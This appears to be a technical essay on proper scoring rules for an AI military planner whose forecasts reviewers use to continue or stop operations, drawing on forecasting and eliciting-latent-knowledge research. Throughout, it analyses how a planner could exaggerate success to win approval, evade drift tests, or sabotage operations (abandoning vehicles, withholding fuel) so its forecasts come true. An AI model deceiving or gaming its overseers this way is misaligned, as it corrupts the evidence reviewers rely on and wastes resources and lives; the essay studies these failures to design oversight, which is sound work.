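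Ranges are much easier to score if the planner has an exact probability in mind and the reviewers only want it rounded. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, study weather offices that publish statements such as "chance of rain: 10–20%". If the office fixes the bands in advance, proper scores exist. Applying the Brier score to the middle of the band works only if all the bands are equally wide. For example, if two neighbouring bands run from 12.5% to 25% and from 25% to 50%, a forecaster whose probability is 26% should choose the upper band. But 26% is closer to the middle of the lower band (18.75%) than to that of the upper band (37.5%), so the forecaster scores better on average by choosing the lower one. Subtracting a quarter of the band's squared width from the penalty fixes this.

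Reviewers might also let the planner name several possible outcomes without probabilities, such as "16 to 25 lost, or 26 to 35". They would then have to decide how much credit a vague but correct answer deserves. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten knew of no practical way to decide this, so in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) they devised one for users of classification software. The user compares two sets of results. One classifier might name the right class 80% of the time, while a more cautious one names it 65% of the time and gives a pair containing it another 20%. A user who finds these equally good values a correct pair at three-quarters of a correct single answer. Each comparison halves the range of possible values for that fraction. Reviewers could make the same comparisons for loss forecasts, but if they gave full credit for pairs, the planner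 would never name a single outcome.

For most purposes it is simpler to require one probability for each event.

### Two campaigns that look the same at every checkpoint

A forecast can meet all these requirements on days 10, 20 and 30 and still leave out whether the force will recover from early losses. This omission matters especially for a plan that is supposed to get worse before it gets better. Suppose the staff record at each checkpoint whether the force is short of vehicles, meaning that fewer than 170 of its 200 are fit for use. Under the recovering plan, the force makes costly attacks whenever the enemy leaves an opening, and mechanics repair most of the damage within ten days. Under the failing plan, the damage usually lasts.

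| | Recovering plan | Failing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Short on day 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Short on day 20 | 30% | 30% |
| Short on day 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Short on day 20 if short on day 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Short on day 20 if not short on day 10 | 39% | 4% |
| Short on all three days | 0.3% | 24.3% |

(The chances for day 30 depend on day 20 in the same way as those for day 20 depend on day 10.)

A planner with the failing plan and a planner with the recovering plan can both truthfully report 30% for each day, so scoring the days separately can't distinguish the two plans. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) likewise found in simulations that applying the continuous ranked probability score to each quantity separately could not detect changes in the correlations between them.

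The planner therefore has to file a joint forecast, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of results. A yes-or-no question at three checkpoints has eight possible sequences. The four bands of losses have 64, which a computer can still handle easily.

### Scoring a sequence

The logarithmic score suits joint forecasts because it splits into one step per checkpoint. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the results on days 10, 20 and 30, the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities gives

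$$\ln p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \ln p(x_1) + \ln p(x_2 \mid x_1) + \ln p(x_3 \mid x_1,x_2) .$$

The reviewers can calculate the first term on day 10 and add the others as results come in. Each term is a proper score for the planner's forecast for its day, given the earlier results.

Suppose a planner with the failing plan submits the recovering plan's joint forecast, and the force is short on all three days. On day 10 the planner loses 1.2 nats, the same as if it had told the truth. On days 20 and 30 it loses 2.3 nats each time, instead of the 0.1 it would have lost by telling the truth. Averaged over all eight sequences, the lie adds 1.5 nats to its loss. If the reviewers had scored the three days separately, the lie would have added nothing.

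Gneiting and Raftery offer an alternative called the energy score, which extends the continuous ranked probability score to several quantities at once. Written as a penalty, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-x\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert ,$$

where $x$ is the list of actual results, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists. It is strictly proper for forecasts whose expected distances are finite. Reviewers can calculate it from samples, so the planner could simply submit a thousand simulated campaigns. It also gives credit for near misses, as the logarithmic score does not. But the reviewers have to put vehicles, kilometres and days of delay on a common scale before they can measure distances between them.

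The energy score's main weakness is in measuring how quantities depend on one another, which a joint forecast is meant to capture. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that earlier researchers criticised the score as insensitive to errors in this dependence. The vehicle example shows this too. If "short" counts as 1 and "not short" as 0, a planner with the failing plan expects an energy penalty of 0.40 if it reports truthfully and 0.50 if it reports the recovering plan's forecast, which is a quarter more. The same lie raises its expected logarithmic penalty from 1.05 to 2.57. Lying brings a higher expected penalty under both rules, but chance results will hide the lie more easily under the energy score.

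### Naming failure in advance

A joint forecast contains conditional forecasts, such as the chance that the force is still short on day 20 if it was short on day 10. Before the operation starts, the reviewers can ask the planner to state the most important ones in plain sentences, and in particular to say which results would show that the plan has failed.

The chance of being short on both day 10 and day 20 is 3% with the recovering plan and 27% with the failing plan. If the planner has named two consecutive shortages as a sign of failure, it can't describe them on day 20 as the expected dip before a recovery. It should also give the probability that the force would still take its objective by day 30 after two such shortages. If that probability is 10%, the planner's own forecast gives the reviewers a reason to stop.

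A deceptive planner might name only absurd signs of failure, such as the loss of all 200 vehicles. The reviewers can reject these because a bad plan would hardly ever produce them either. A useful sign must be rare under a sound plan and fairly common under a bad one. The planner can supply the sign's probability under a sound plan, but the reviewers need another source for its probability under a bad one, since a deceptive planner can't be relied on to describe its real plan. Even a good sign will miss many bad plans. For example, the failing plan avoids shortages on both day 10 and day 20 almost three times out of four.

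### Do the planner's revisions add up?

The reviewers will probably want updated forecasts during the campaign, while keeping the original sealed for scoring. Suppose the planner restates at each checkpoint its probability that the force will take the objective by day 30. If it is honest, its revisions won't drift in a direction it could have predicted. A planner that says 80% today but expects its forecast in ten days to be 70% on average should say 70% now. An approval-seeking planner that releases bad news gradually produces this kind of drift.

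Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same principle to build a test that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the current probability, so uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. If a forecaster updates correctly on new evidence, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

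The reason is a line of algebra. If the probability changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(\pi'-\pi)^2 - \big[\pi(1-\pi)-\pi'(1-\pi')\big] = (2\pi-1)(\pi-\pi') .$$

Without predictable drift, $\pi'$ equals $\pi$ on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for the sum over any number of revisions.

In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, $0.25 \times 0.75$.

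Suppose a planner claims an 80% chance of success for plans that actually have a 50% chance, and keeps that figure until the result is known. Its probability then rises by 20 points half the time and falls by 80 points the other half. The average movement is 0.34, but the initial uncertainty was only 0.16. Over many campaigns, the reviewers would see about twice as much movement as honest forecasts should produce.

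One campaign is rarely enough to test a forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a correct forecaster starts at 50%, its total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time. They also prove a tighter limit of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is near 1.31. Three revisions starting from 50% can't produce more than 2.25, and they reach that only if the forecast goes to 100%, then 0%, then 100% again, or the reverse. Daily revisions would give the reviewers more to examine. For a test that pools many forecasts, the paper's rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 12 campaigns that each start at 50%. The paper also shows that no single series of forecasts can fail for moving too little, because a long run of tiny changes may be what the evidence justified.

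The test needs more information if the planner revises its expected number of losses instead of a probability. An honest planner's squared changes should add up, on average, to the fall in its variance, so each revision has to include a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 5 vehicles, the planner expects its squared changes to total 25 by the time the result is known. A single jump from 20 to 40 contributes 400, but reviewers couldn't tell whether that was unusual without the standard deviation.

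A deceptive planner could pass this test by keeping its private knowledge to itself and revising its forecasts as a well-informed outsider would, since those revisions wouldn't drift either. Honest forecasters can also fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than correct updating would produce. Too much movement is a reason to distrust a planner's forecasts, but it may come from the ordinary errors people make.

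### What specific forecasts cost

A planner can give one probability for each event and still make a wide forecast. The honest planner facing unfamiliar air defences can meet every requirement so far. But if the reviewers also capped the width of 80% ranges at 12.8 vehicles, the width of the sound plan's range, this planner's best "80%" range would contain the actual losses only 38% of the time.

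However, a single probability doesn't show how well supported it is. A 35% based on a long record looks the same as a 35% picked from the middle of "10% to 60%". A conditional forecast can show part of the difference. The planner could say that its figure will change to either 10% or 60% after the first contact with the air defences, and that it considers both equally likely. Reviewers could score this forecast and see what they would learn by waiting. But a planner that can't choose between 10% and 60% may also be unable to say how likely each one is.

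An enemy that stole a specific forecast would also learn when the commanders expect their heaviest losses and how many vehicles they expect to have left. The signs of failure are probably the most dangerous part to reveal. If the enemy knows that shortages on days 10 and 20 will end the campaign, it can try to cause them, even if that requires sacrifices it would otherwise refuse to make.

The reviewers can limit this risk by letting very few people read the forecast. The staff who count vehicles need the definitions and the dates, but not the probabilities. Using fewer and wider bands of losses would also reveal less, but it would make the test less precise. Two bands, "up to 25" and "more than 25", would still separate the sound plan from the deceptive one, but they would treat losses of 30 and 100 vehicles as the same result.

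## Does a scoring rule still reward honesty when the forecast decides whether the plan continues?

A scoring rule alone doesn't guarantee honesty when the forecast also affects whether the plan is approved. The planner's payoff then includes approval as well as the score, so whether it lies depends on how much score it would lose by lying and how much it values approval.

Suppose that on day 10 the reviewers ask the planner for the probability that the operation will take its objective by day 30. They will stop the plan if the answer is too low, and they will give the answer a Brier score when the operation ends.

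### Forecasters with and without a stake

Basing a decision on a forecast can distort the forecaster's incentives even if the forecaster doesn't care what the decision is. Othman and Sandholm (2010) considered a decision-maker who asks an expert for each option's chance of success and then picks the option with the highest reported chance. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike, such as the Brier score) gives the expert good incentives in this setting.

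Suppose that plan A has a 50% chance of succeeding and plan B has a 10% chance. If the planner reports both honestly, the reviewers choose A, and the planner expects a score of −0.25. If it claims that A has only a 5% chance, the reviewers choose B. The planner then expects a score of −0.09 for its honest forecast of B, and nobody finds out that its figure for A was false, because A is never tried. So a planner that only maximizes its expected score would steer the reviewers towards the plan that will probably fail, because that failure is easier to predict.

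Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) explain in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that this happens because a decision-maker can score only the forecasts for the option it picks, which can make some options worth more to the forecaster than others. Lovén and Tarkoma credit them with identifying the decision rules that avoid this, which are those that give every option some chance of selection. The reviewers could, for example, continue one rejected plan in twenty at random and multiply its score by 20, so that on average the planner earns what it would if they scored every plan. But to grade those forecasts, they would have to carry out operations they expected to fail.

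*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who, unlike these, wants a particular decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster gets a small kickback if she chooses the hall. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, under which the mayor pays the forecaster an amount that, added to the forecaster's gain from her decision, equals a proper score. She could do this by deducting the value of the kickback from a proper score whenever she picks the hall.

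That works if she knows what the kickback is worth to the forecaster and can deduct it. Lovén and Tarkoma use Boutilier's forecaster but ask what a decision-maker should do if she can't control the payments and can choose only how to respond to the forecast. This is closer to the reviewers' position, since they receive a finished planner and can only approve or refuse what it proposes.

### Why the best approval rule invites misreporting

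Let $q$ be the planner's belief that the operation will succeed (which the model treats as the true chance), $r$ the probability it reports, and $a(r)$ the chance that the reviewers let the plan continue after that report. Under the Brier score, the planner chooses $r$ to maximize

$$\gamma\,a(r)\;-\;\beta\,(r-q)^2 .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the approval prize and $\beta$ is the accuracy weight, or how much the planner values each point of score. The squared term is the score the planner expects to lose by reporting $r$ when it believes $q$. Another scoring rule would change only that term.

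The planner's choice depends only on the ratio $\gamma/\beta$, which is the prize measured in points of score. With a ratio of 0.09, the planner would give up to 0.09 points of expected Brier score to win approval, which is the amount it would lose by misstating a probability by 30 percentage points ($0.3^2 = 0.09$).

The scoring rule penalises small lies very lightly. Misstating a probability by one percentage point loses 0.0001, and misstating it by ten loses 0.01. So if a slightly higher report slightly improves the chance of approval, some exaggeration is worthwhile. If the chance of approval simply equalled the reported probability, a planner with a ratio of 0.09 would add 4.5 percentage points to the true probability, whatever it was, unless it was already close to 100%. Reviewers could then subtract the 4.5 points to recover the honest figure.

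They would still make poor decisions. Suppose the reviewers value success at 60, failure at -40, and stopping the plan at 0. They break even on a plan with a 40% chance of success, so they want to continue every plan above 40% and stop every plan below it. Under the straight-line rule, they would continue a 30% plan about a third of the time and stop a 60% plan about as often.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can sort the plans correctly, and that any rule that sorts them correctly makes some planners misreport. If the reviewers control only the approval decision, the planner stays honest in every case only if its report doesn't affect its chance of approval, which makes the report useless for deciding. So if the reviewers choose the approval rule that serves them best, they lose truthful reports.

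### A bar high enough to absorb the lie

If any plan with a reported chance of at least 40% is allowed to continue, a planner with a ratio of 0.09 will overstate its chance by up to 30 points to get approval. Every such planner with a true chance above 10% would then be approved.

Lovén and Tarkoma propose raising the bar for approval until a planner at the break-even point would lose exactly as much by lying as it would gain from approval. In this example, the bar rises to 70%.

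| True chance | Report if the bar is 40% | Decision | Report if the bar is 70% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Stop | 5% | Stop |
| 20% | 40% | Continue | 20% | Stop |
| 35% | 40% | Continue | 35% | Stop |
| 45% | 45% | Continue | 70% | Continue |
| 60% | 60% | Continue | 70% | Continue |
| 80% | 80% | Continue | 80% | Continue |

A planner with a true chance of 35% would have to overstate by 35 points to clear the higher bar. That would lower its expected score by 0.12, more than the 0.09 it would gain from approval, so it tells the truth and the reviewers stop it. A planner with a true chance of 45% needs to overstate by only 25 points, which lowers its expected score by 0.06, so it lies and gets through. Every planner with a true chance between 40% and 70% reports exactly 70%. The reviewers make the right decision each time, although many of the reports they approve are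 false.

The reviewers can set this bar without knowing how common bad plans are, which helps a staff with no archive of AI plans to learn from. But they need to know which scoring rule the planner faces. Lovén and Tarkoma put the bar at 70% for the Brier score and 62% for one alternative.

The model also assumes that the planner is penalized for inaccuracy whether or not the plan continues, but nobody learns whether a stopped operation would have succeeded. If stopped planners received no penalty, a planner with a true chance of 80% would prefer to be stopped, because its expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is 0.16 and approval is worth only 0.09 to it. The reviewers can fix this by giving every stopped plan a penalty of 0.24, the expected penalty for an honest forecast when the true chance is 40%. The same plans then pass the 70% bar as before, but a planner that expects to be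 stopped no longer has a reason to report accurately.

Officers differ in how cautious they are, so the planner's chance of approval may rise gradually with the figure it reports instead of jumping at an exact bar. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a gradual rise sorts plans just as well as an exact bar if it is steep enough. In the example, the chance can rise in a straight line from zero at a reported 55% to certainty at 70%.

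A slower climb causes mistakes. If the climb started at 45%, a planner with a true chance of 39% would report 57%, and its plan would continue about half the time. A planner with a true chance of 50% would report 68%, and its plan would still have an 8% chance of being stopped. The losses from such mistakes are small if the climb is only slightly less steep than required, because near that point they grow with the cube of the shortfall.

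### Who else relies on the number

Lovén and Tarkoma argue that the false reports do no harm if the decision-maker uses them only to approve or refuse. They do cause harm if someone else acts on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score, or if an analyst averages it with other forecasts that share the same exaggeration.

Others who rely on the planner's number, such as medical units and neighbouring commands, would prepare for a 30% chance of failure when the planner believed it was 55%. If plans reported as 70% likely to succeed had true chances spread evenly between 40% and 70%, they would succeed 55% of the time on average. A military staff could correct for that average, but they couldn't work out the true chance for any particular plan.

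Forecast-based review relies on the number too, and a planner that believed 45% but reported 70% has given the reviewers a false yardstick. The high bar therefore solves the problem of whom to approve and damages the evidence they would use at the next checkpoint. (A full trajectory forecast contains many numbers and leads to several decisions. Lovén and Tarkoma prove their results about the bar for one number and one decision, so how far the results carry over is uncertain.)

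### When the prize is too large for the score

The bar can't go above 100%, because no planner can report a higher chance. For a planner with a true chance of 40%, claiming certainty worsens its expected Brier score by $0.6^2 = 0.36$ points. If approval is worth more than that, no bar keeps out every plan below the break-even point. If approval is worth 0.5 points, every planner with a true chance above 29% would gain by claiming certainty.

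Cautious reviewers reach this limit sooner. If failure would do so much harm that they continue only plans with at least an 80% chance of success, a planner whose plan has exactly that chance would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.04 by claiming certainty. The ratio of 0.09, which was manageable before, is now too large. The Brier score therefore deters exaggeration less when failure would do more harm.

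Reviewers can still reduce the prize by approving plans at random. If they continue a plan only when the planner claims 100%, and then only with a probability of 0.36 divided by the ratio, planners with bad plans again gain nothing by lying. Reviewers would then continue 72% of the plans claimed to be certain when the ratio is 0.5, and 10% when it is 3.6. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no other approval rule that rejects practically all bad plans does better. Under the random rule, every planner with a plan worth approving claims to be certain, and the reviewers reject some good plans at random.

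The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a planner that claims certainty and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty. A suitable bar exists for every finite ratio, but it can be very high. With a break-even point of 40%, the bar is about 93.6% if the prize is worth 1 nat and about 99.992% if it is worth 5 nats. In the second case, a planner whose sound plan has a true 80% chance of success has to claim near-certainty to get it approved.

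In both cases the reviewers have to know the ratio, because a wrong estimate can lead them to continue bad plans or stop good ones. Suppose they set the Brier bar at 70% because they think the ratio is 0.09. If it is really 0.16, they will continue every plan with a true chance above 30%. If it is 0.04, they will stop good plans with true chances between 40% and 50%. Under the logarithmic score, if they set the bar for a prize of 1 nat but the prize were really worth 2 nats, they would continue plans with a true chance as low as 13%.

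### Charging for approval

If the reviewers could adjust the planner's payoff, they could return to Boutilier's remedy. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any payoff scheme that makes honesty optimal amounts to a proper score with a deduction for approval, and that the deduction must exactly equal the prize. In the example, the reviewers would set the approval threshold back to 40% and deduct 0.09 points from the score of every planner they approved. The deduction would cancel the prize, so the planner would have no reason to misreport.

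The charge has to equal what approval is worth to the planner. If the reviewers deducted 0.08 instead, approval would still be worth 0.01, and planners with true chances between 30% and 40% would claim 40%. If they deducted 0.10, planners with true chances between 40% and 50% would report slightly less than 40% to avoid the charge. Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision-maker has only a rough idea of the expert's interests. The limits are tighter if the penalty for misreporting is largest near the point where the decision changes.

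Whenever a workable bar exists, the charge makes the reports honest but doesn't improve the decisions. Lovén and Tarkoma also point out that an AI system can't pay such a charge if it has no budget and its developers set its rewards during training. It is similarly unclear what a trained system loses when it gets a bad score.

### Why would an AI care about its score?

All the calculations above give the planner some accuracy weight. A human forecaster has one because money or reputation depends on the score, but in an AI system it has to come from somewhere else.

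A planner's motive to score well could come from training on scored forecasts. The system doesn't need to care about the score at first, because training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Telling a planner after training, "We will grade your forecasts with the Brier score," only adds a sentence to its instructions. That sentence has no effect unless training has left the system inclined to pursue announced scores, or the score affects something else the system wants, such as the approval of its next plan.

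Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An auction can get people to reveal what an object is worth to them because the winner actually receives it. A scoring rule likewise relies on the forecaster actually being rewarded according to the score. After release, a language model is usually neither rewarded for honest answers nor penalized for dishonest ones, so training has to produce honesty that lasts without these incentives.

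Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that developers can influence the ratio. If the same training process rewards a system for both accuracy and getting permission to act, $\gamma/\beta$ is the weight on permission divided by the weight on accuracy. Cutting the ratio from 0.09 to 0.01 would lower the bar in the example from 70% to 50%, and no planner would overstate by more than 10 points. But this assumes that the finished system weighs permission against accuracy in the same proportion as its training did, which neither the developers nor the reviewers can easily check.

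A score can also matter somewhat more to the planner after release if the reviewers use it to decide how much freedom the planner gets later. Lovén and Tarkoma expect that a credible threat to withdraw a system's autonomy would reduce what the system gains by exaggerating, though they don't analyse repeated dealings. The threat works only if the planner wants future approvals and the reviewers can catch the lie, which may take more checkpoints than one operation provides.

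A planner with a hidden aim may want neither a good score nor another operation. If the deceptive planner in the running example will have what it wants by day 9, its accuracy weight is close to zero and the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is enormous. To keep it honest, the reviewers would have to approve almost nothing under the Brier score, or set a bar indistinguishable from certainty under the logarithmic score. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the confident lie would lose the planner 14.4 vehicles' worth of score, but that loss would barely matter to it. A better scoring rule doesn't help, because the planner gives practically no weight to any penalty the rule imposes.

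The reviewers can still influence such a planner by withholding resources that its hidden aim requires. If that aim needs 40 vehicles and the reviewers release only 20 before the first checkpoint, the planner must pass the checkpoint to succeed. It then has a reason, unrelated to the score, to keep its early losses close to its forecast.

### What training on correct answers can guarantee

Developers might hope to avoid all this by training the planner to be honest. Friedl and colleagues examine whether this could work in a mathematical model of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. In one of their examples, a system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining.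 Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the system itself considers most likely.

In their model, if a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its best guess will be correct. Its honest answer is then also the true one, so rewarding correct answers rewards honesty.

However, developers reward the answers their evaluator judges correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally by the training reward will be dishonest, giving the answers the evaluator expects even when it believes something else.

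They also prove that a flawless evaluator doesn't guarantee honesty. The argument runs as follows.

1. If the evaluator is always right during training, a system that aims to say what is true gives the same answers as one that aims to say what the evaluator will accept. Both earn the same reward.
2. A training method that judges systems only by their behaviour and is indifferent between equally capable ones may therefore produce either.
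3. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, the two systems give different answers there, and only one of them is honest.

The result doesn't show how often training produces the dishonest system, and it doesn't rule out a method that favours honest systems on other grounds, such as their internal workings. The model assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes. It also covers only a system's single best guess, whereas a scoring rule needs probabilities.

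A more important assumption for a military planner is that the system's answers affect nothing except its own reward. The encouraging result and the proof about an evaluator with predictable mistakes both require this. A planner's forecast also affects whether an operation continues, so neither covers this case. The warning about a flawless evaluator doesn't depend on this assumption, so it still applies.

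Friedl and colleagues base that result on a more general one, that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, training may produce a system with either goal. Suppose the developers train a planner on thousands of exercises in which its forecasts earn a Brier score and never influence a decision. A planner that always reports its beliefs would score exactly as well as one that reports them unless a lie would win it something more valuable, such as approval, so the developers couldn't tell the two apart by their scores. Adding exercises in which a lie could win approval would help, but only if the planner behaved the same way in real operations.

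It is easier to train the planner to forecast vehicle losses honestly, because the reviewers can count the losses afterwards and use the true figure to correct its training. They can't do that for its explanations, such as a false claim that the official mission required 40 losses. Training it to give honest reasons would require an evaluator who knew the real reasons, and a staff that can't fully check the plan has no such evaluator.

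## Can a planner make its forecasts come true by steering the operation?

A planner can make its forecasts come true, or appear to, in three ways. It can order actions that make the outcome match the forecast, such as abandoning working vehicles until losses reach the predicted number. It can submit a forecast that changes what the reviewers do, which then changes the outcome. Or it can falsify the record of the outcome without changing the outcome itself. These need different remedies because an accurate count of lost vehicles, for instance, exposes a false record but doesn't show whether the operation needed to lose them.

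### Why certain failure can score better than likely success

Some probabilities earn the planner a better expected score than others, even when it reports them truthfully, and a planner that gives the orders can change those probabilities.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it equals $1-2(r-y)^2$, so a perfect forecast earns 1. A planner that believes the probability is $q$ and says so expects to earn

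$$q^2+(1-q)^2 ,$$

which is lowest when $q$ is 50%. If the planner thinks the force has a 50% chance of being short of vehicles on day 20, its honest forecast earns 0.5. If it makes the shortage certain by sending vehicles on pointless missions, and forecasts a shortage with 100% probability, it earns 1. Neither forecast is a lie.

Making success certain would also score 1, but failure is usually easier to arrange. Suppose a force has a 70% chance of taking a bridge, which gives an honest planner an expected score of 0.58. Better preparation might raise the chance to 80% and the expected score to 0.68. But the planner could make failure certain and score 1 by holding back the force's fuel. A score-seeking planner would therefore choose to fail here, even though it has no reason to lie about outcomes it can't change.

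Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't remove the reward for certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show that under any such rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probabilities, meaning its graph curves upwards everywhere. Such a function is highest at a point where one outcome is certain.

People face the same temptation. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a company's internal betting market on whether a product release will succeed may reward sabotage.

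In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) study forecasters who predict their own actions. In their example, a worker must photograph a place tomorrow and forecasts how likely she is to go in the daytime. Going in the daytime is worth 10 to her if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, while going at night is worth 8 if it rains and nothing if it is sunny. If it is cloudy, she has no preference. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. If a strictly proper rule pays her at most 5 for her forecast, she does best to forecast 90% and go in the daytime unless it rains. If the maximum were 10, she would do best to forecast 100% and go in the daytime even if it rains.

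Her forecast is accurate both times, but with the larger reward she gives up something valuable to make herself predictable. Oka and colleagues prove that this loss can't exceed the maximum reward. In their simulations, a large enough reward also made forecasters stick to their predicted behaviour when something unexpected happened. That would suit a requester planning a day's photographs, but a commander would not want a planner to stick to its forecast after the enemy did something nobody expected.

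The reviewers want the planner to care a great deal about its score so that it won't lie to win approval. But the more it cares, the more it will sacrifice to make the operation predictable.

### Losing exactly 25 vehicles

The planner in the running example expects to lose 20 vehicles by day 10, with a standard deviation of 5. Its honest 80% range, 13.6 to 26.4, has an expected interval score of about 17.5, where lower is better. Suppose it instead forecasts exactly 25 losses, a range with no width, and on day 10 abandons serviceable vehicles to the enemy until losses reach 25.

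About 84% of the time, the fighting destroys fewer than 25 vehicles, so the planner causes enough further losses to reach 25 and its penalty is zero. The rest of the time, it can't bring destroyed vehicles back, and it loses ten points for each loss above 25. Its expected penalty is about 4.2 points.

| Forecast | Expected penalty | Serviceable vehicles wasted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 to 26.4, no steering | 17.5 | 0 |
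| Exactly 20, then steer | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| Exactly 25, then steer | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Exactly 30, then steer | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Aiming for 20 doesn't help the planner, because the force loses more than 20 vehicles in the fighting alone half the time. So the planner has to forecast a setback somewhat worse than it expects, and then cause it. The reviewers would see a remarkably precise forecast and a result that matched it.

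Whether the planner would do this depends on what a vehicle is worth to it. Aiming for 25 improves its score by 13.4 points and wastes 5.4 vehicles, so it pays if the planner values a vehicle at less than about 2.5 points. (Payments that remove this incentive are taken up later.)

A planner can also start wasting vehicles after filing an honest forecast. If it forecast losses of 13.6 to 26.4 vehicles and has lost only 10 by the last evening, each further loss up to the lower limit reduces its penalty by ten points. It would then gain by abandoning three more vehicles unless it valued each at ten points or more.

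*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes a close parallel in software engineering. A manager predicts how long a task will take, and a worker carries it out. The worker can't finish sooner than his best effort allows, but he can always slow down, just as a planner can add losses but not undo them. Suppose the company penalises the manager by the square of her error in days and gives the worker a score of twice the predicted time minus the actual time. This score seems to reward him for finishing quickly.

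If the task takes 8 or 12 days with equal probability, an honest prediction of 10 days gives the worker an average score of 10 and the manager an average penalty of 4. But if they agree on 15 days and the worker delays finishing until day 15, he scores 15 and she has no penalty. An AI planner that both makes the forecast and directs the operation can do this alone.

The planner can also steer without wasting vehicles, by holding back risky missions until after the first checkpoint. The extra losses then appear in the day 20 count, which deters the planner only if it still cares about its score by then. The reviewers could make missions harder to postpone by requiring a forecast for every day and keeping the checkpoint dates secret from the planner.

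### When the reviewers react to the forecast

A planner can influence the operation through its forecast alone. Researchers call such a forecast performative. Boeken and colleagues show that sometimes no correct forecast exists. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Social distancing prevents the cases, which happen if the forecast is too low to trigger it.

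Suppose the reviewers of a military plan send a supply convoy whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is above 50%, and the convoy always prevents the shortage that would otherwise occur. Then every forecast the planner could make is wrong. The planner can avoid this by making separate forecasts for what will happen with and without the convoy. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it is conditional on. This approach could fail if the drivers heard the forecast and saved fuel because of it.

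Short-range forecasts are another way to limit the problem. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only a short time ahead, so that new health measures would have little effect on the results. Closely spaced checkpoints would likewise give the reviewers less time to change the outcome being forecast.

If the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, without the sudden jump at 50%, at least one forecast is self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fixed point, meaning a forecast $p$ for which $f(p)=p$, where $f(p)$ is what the forecaster believes after announcing $p$. They treat this as the standard of honesty because the forecaster still believes the number after accounting for the forecast's own effects.

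The paper's bank-run example has three fixed points, where the forecast matches the chance of a run that it produces: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, 10% and 90% each earn 0.82 and 60% earns 0.52, so even a forecaster limited to honest forecasts would prefer an extreme one. But the highest-scoring forecast is 100%, which earns 0.89 and pushes the real chance of a run to 94.6%, so an AI maximizing its score would exaggerate the danger and help to bring it about.

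The military planner's case might be milder. Suppose that an operation has a 20% chance of failing, and that reviewers give more support to operations that look likely to succeed. For each percentage point that the planner's forecast is above or below 20%, the real chance of failure rises or falls by a fifth of a point. If the planner forecasts 20%, it is right and expects a Brier score of −0.16. If it forecasts 10%, the extra support lowers the real chance to 18%, and it expects −0.154, the best score it can get, even though it knows the forecast is false.

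The best-scoring forecast generally differs from a fixed point because the scoring penalty for a small misstatement is so slight, as it is for a planner seeking approval. The gain from a more predictable outcome is proportional to the misstatement, while the penalty is proportional to its square, so the gain is larger close to the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the outcome's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

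### How large can the error be?

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, the limit is

$$|p-f(p)| \;\le\; L\,\bigl|p-\tfrac12\bigr| ,$$

where $L$ is the largest amount by which the real chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. In the military example, $L$ is a fifth and the planner's forecast of 10% is 40 points from the middle, so the error can be at most 8 points. It is exactly 8. Whatever the forecast, an $L$ of a fifth keeps the error to 10 points or less.

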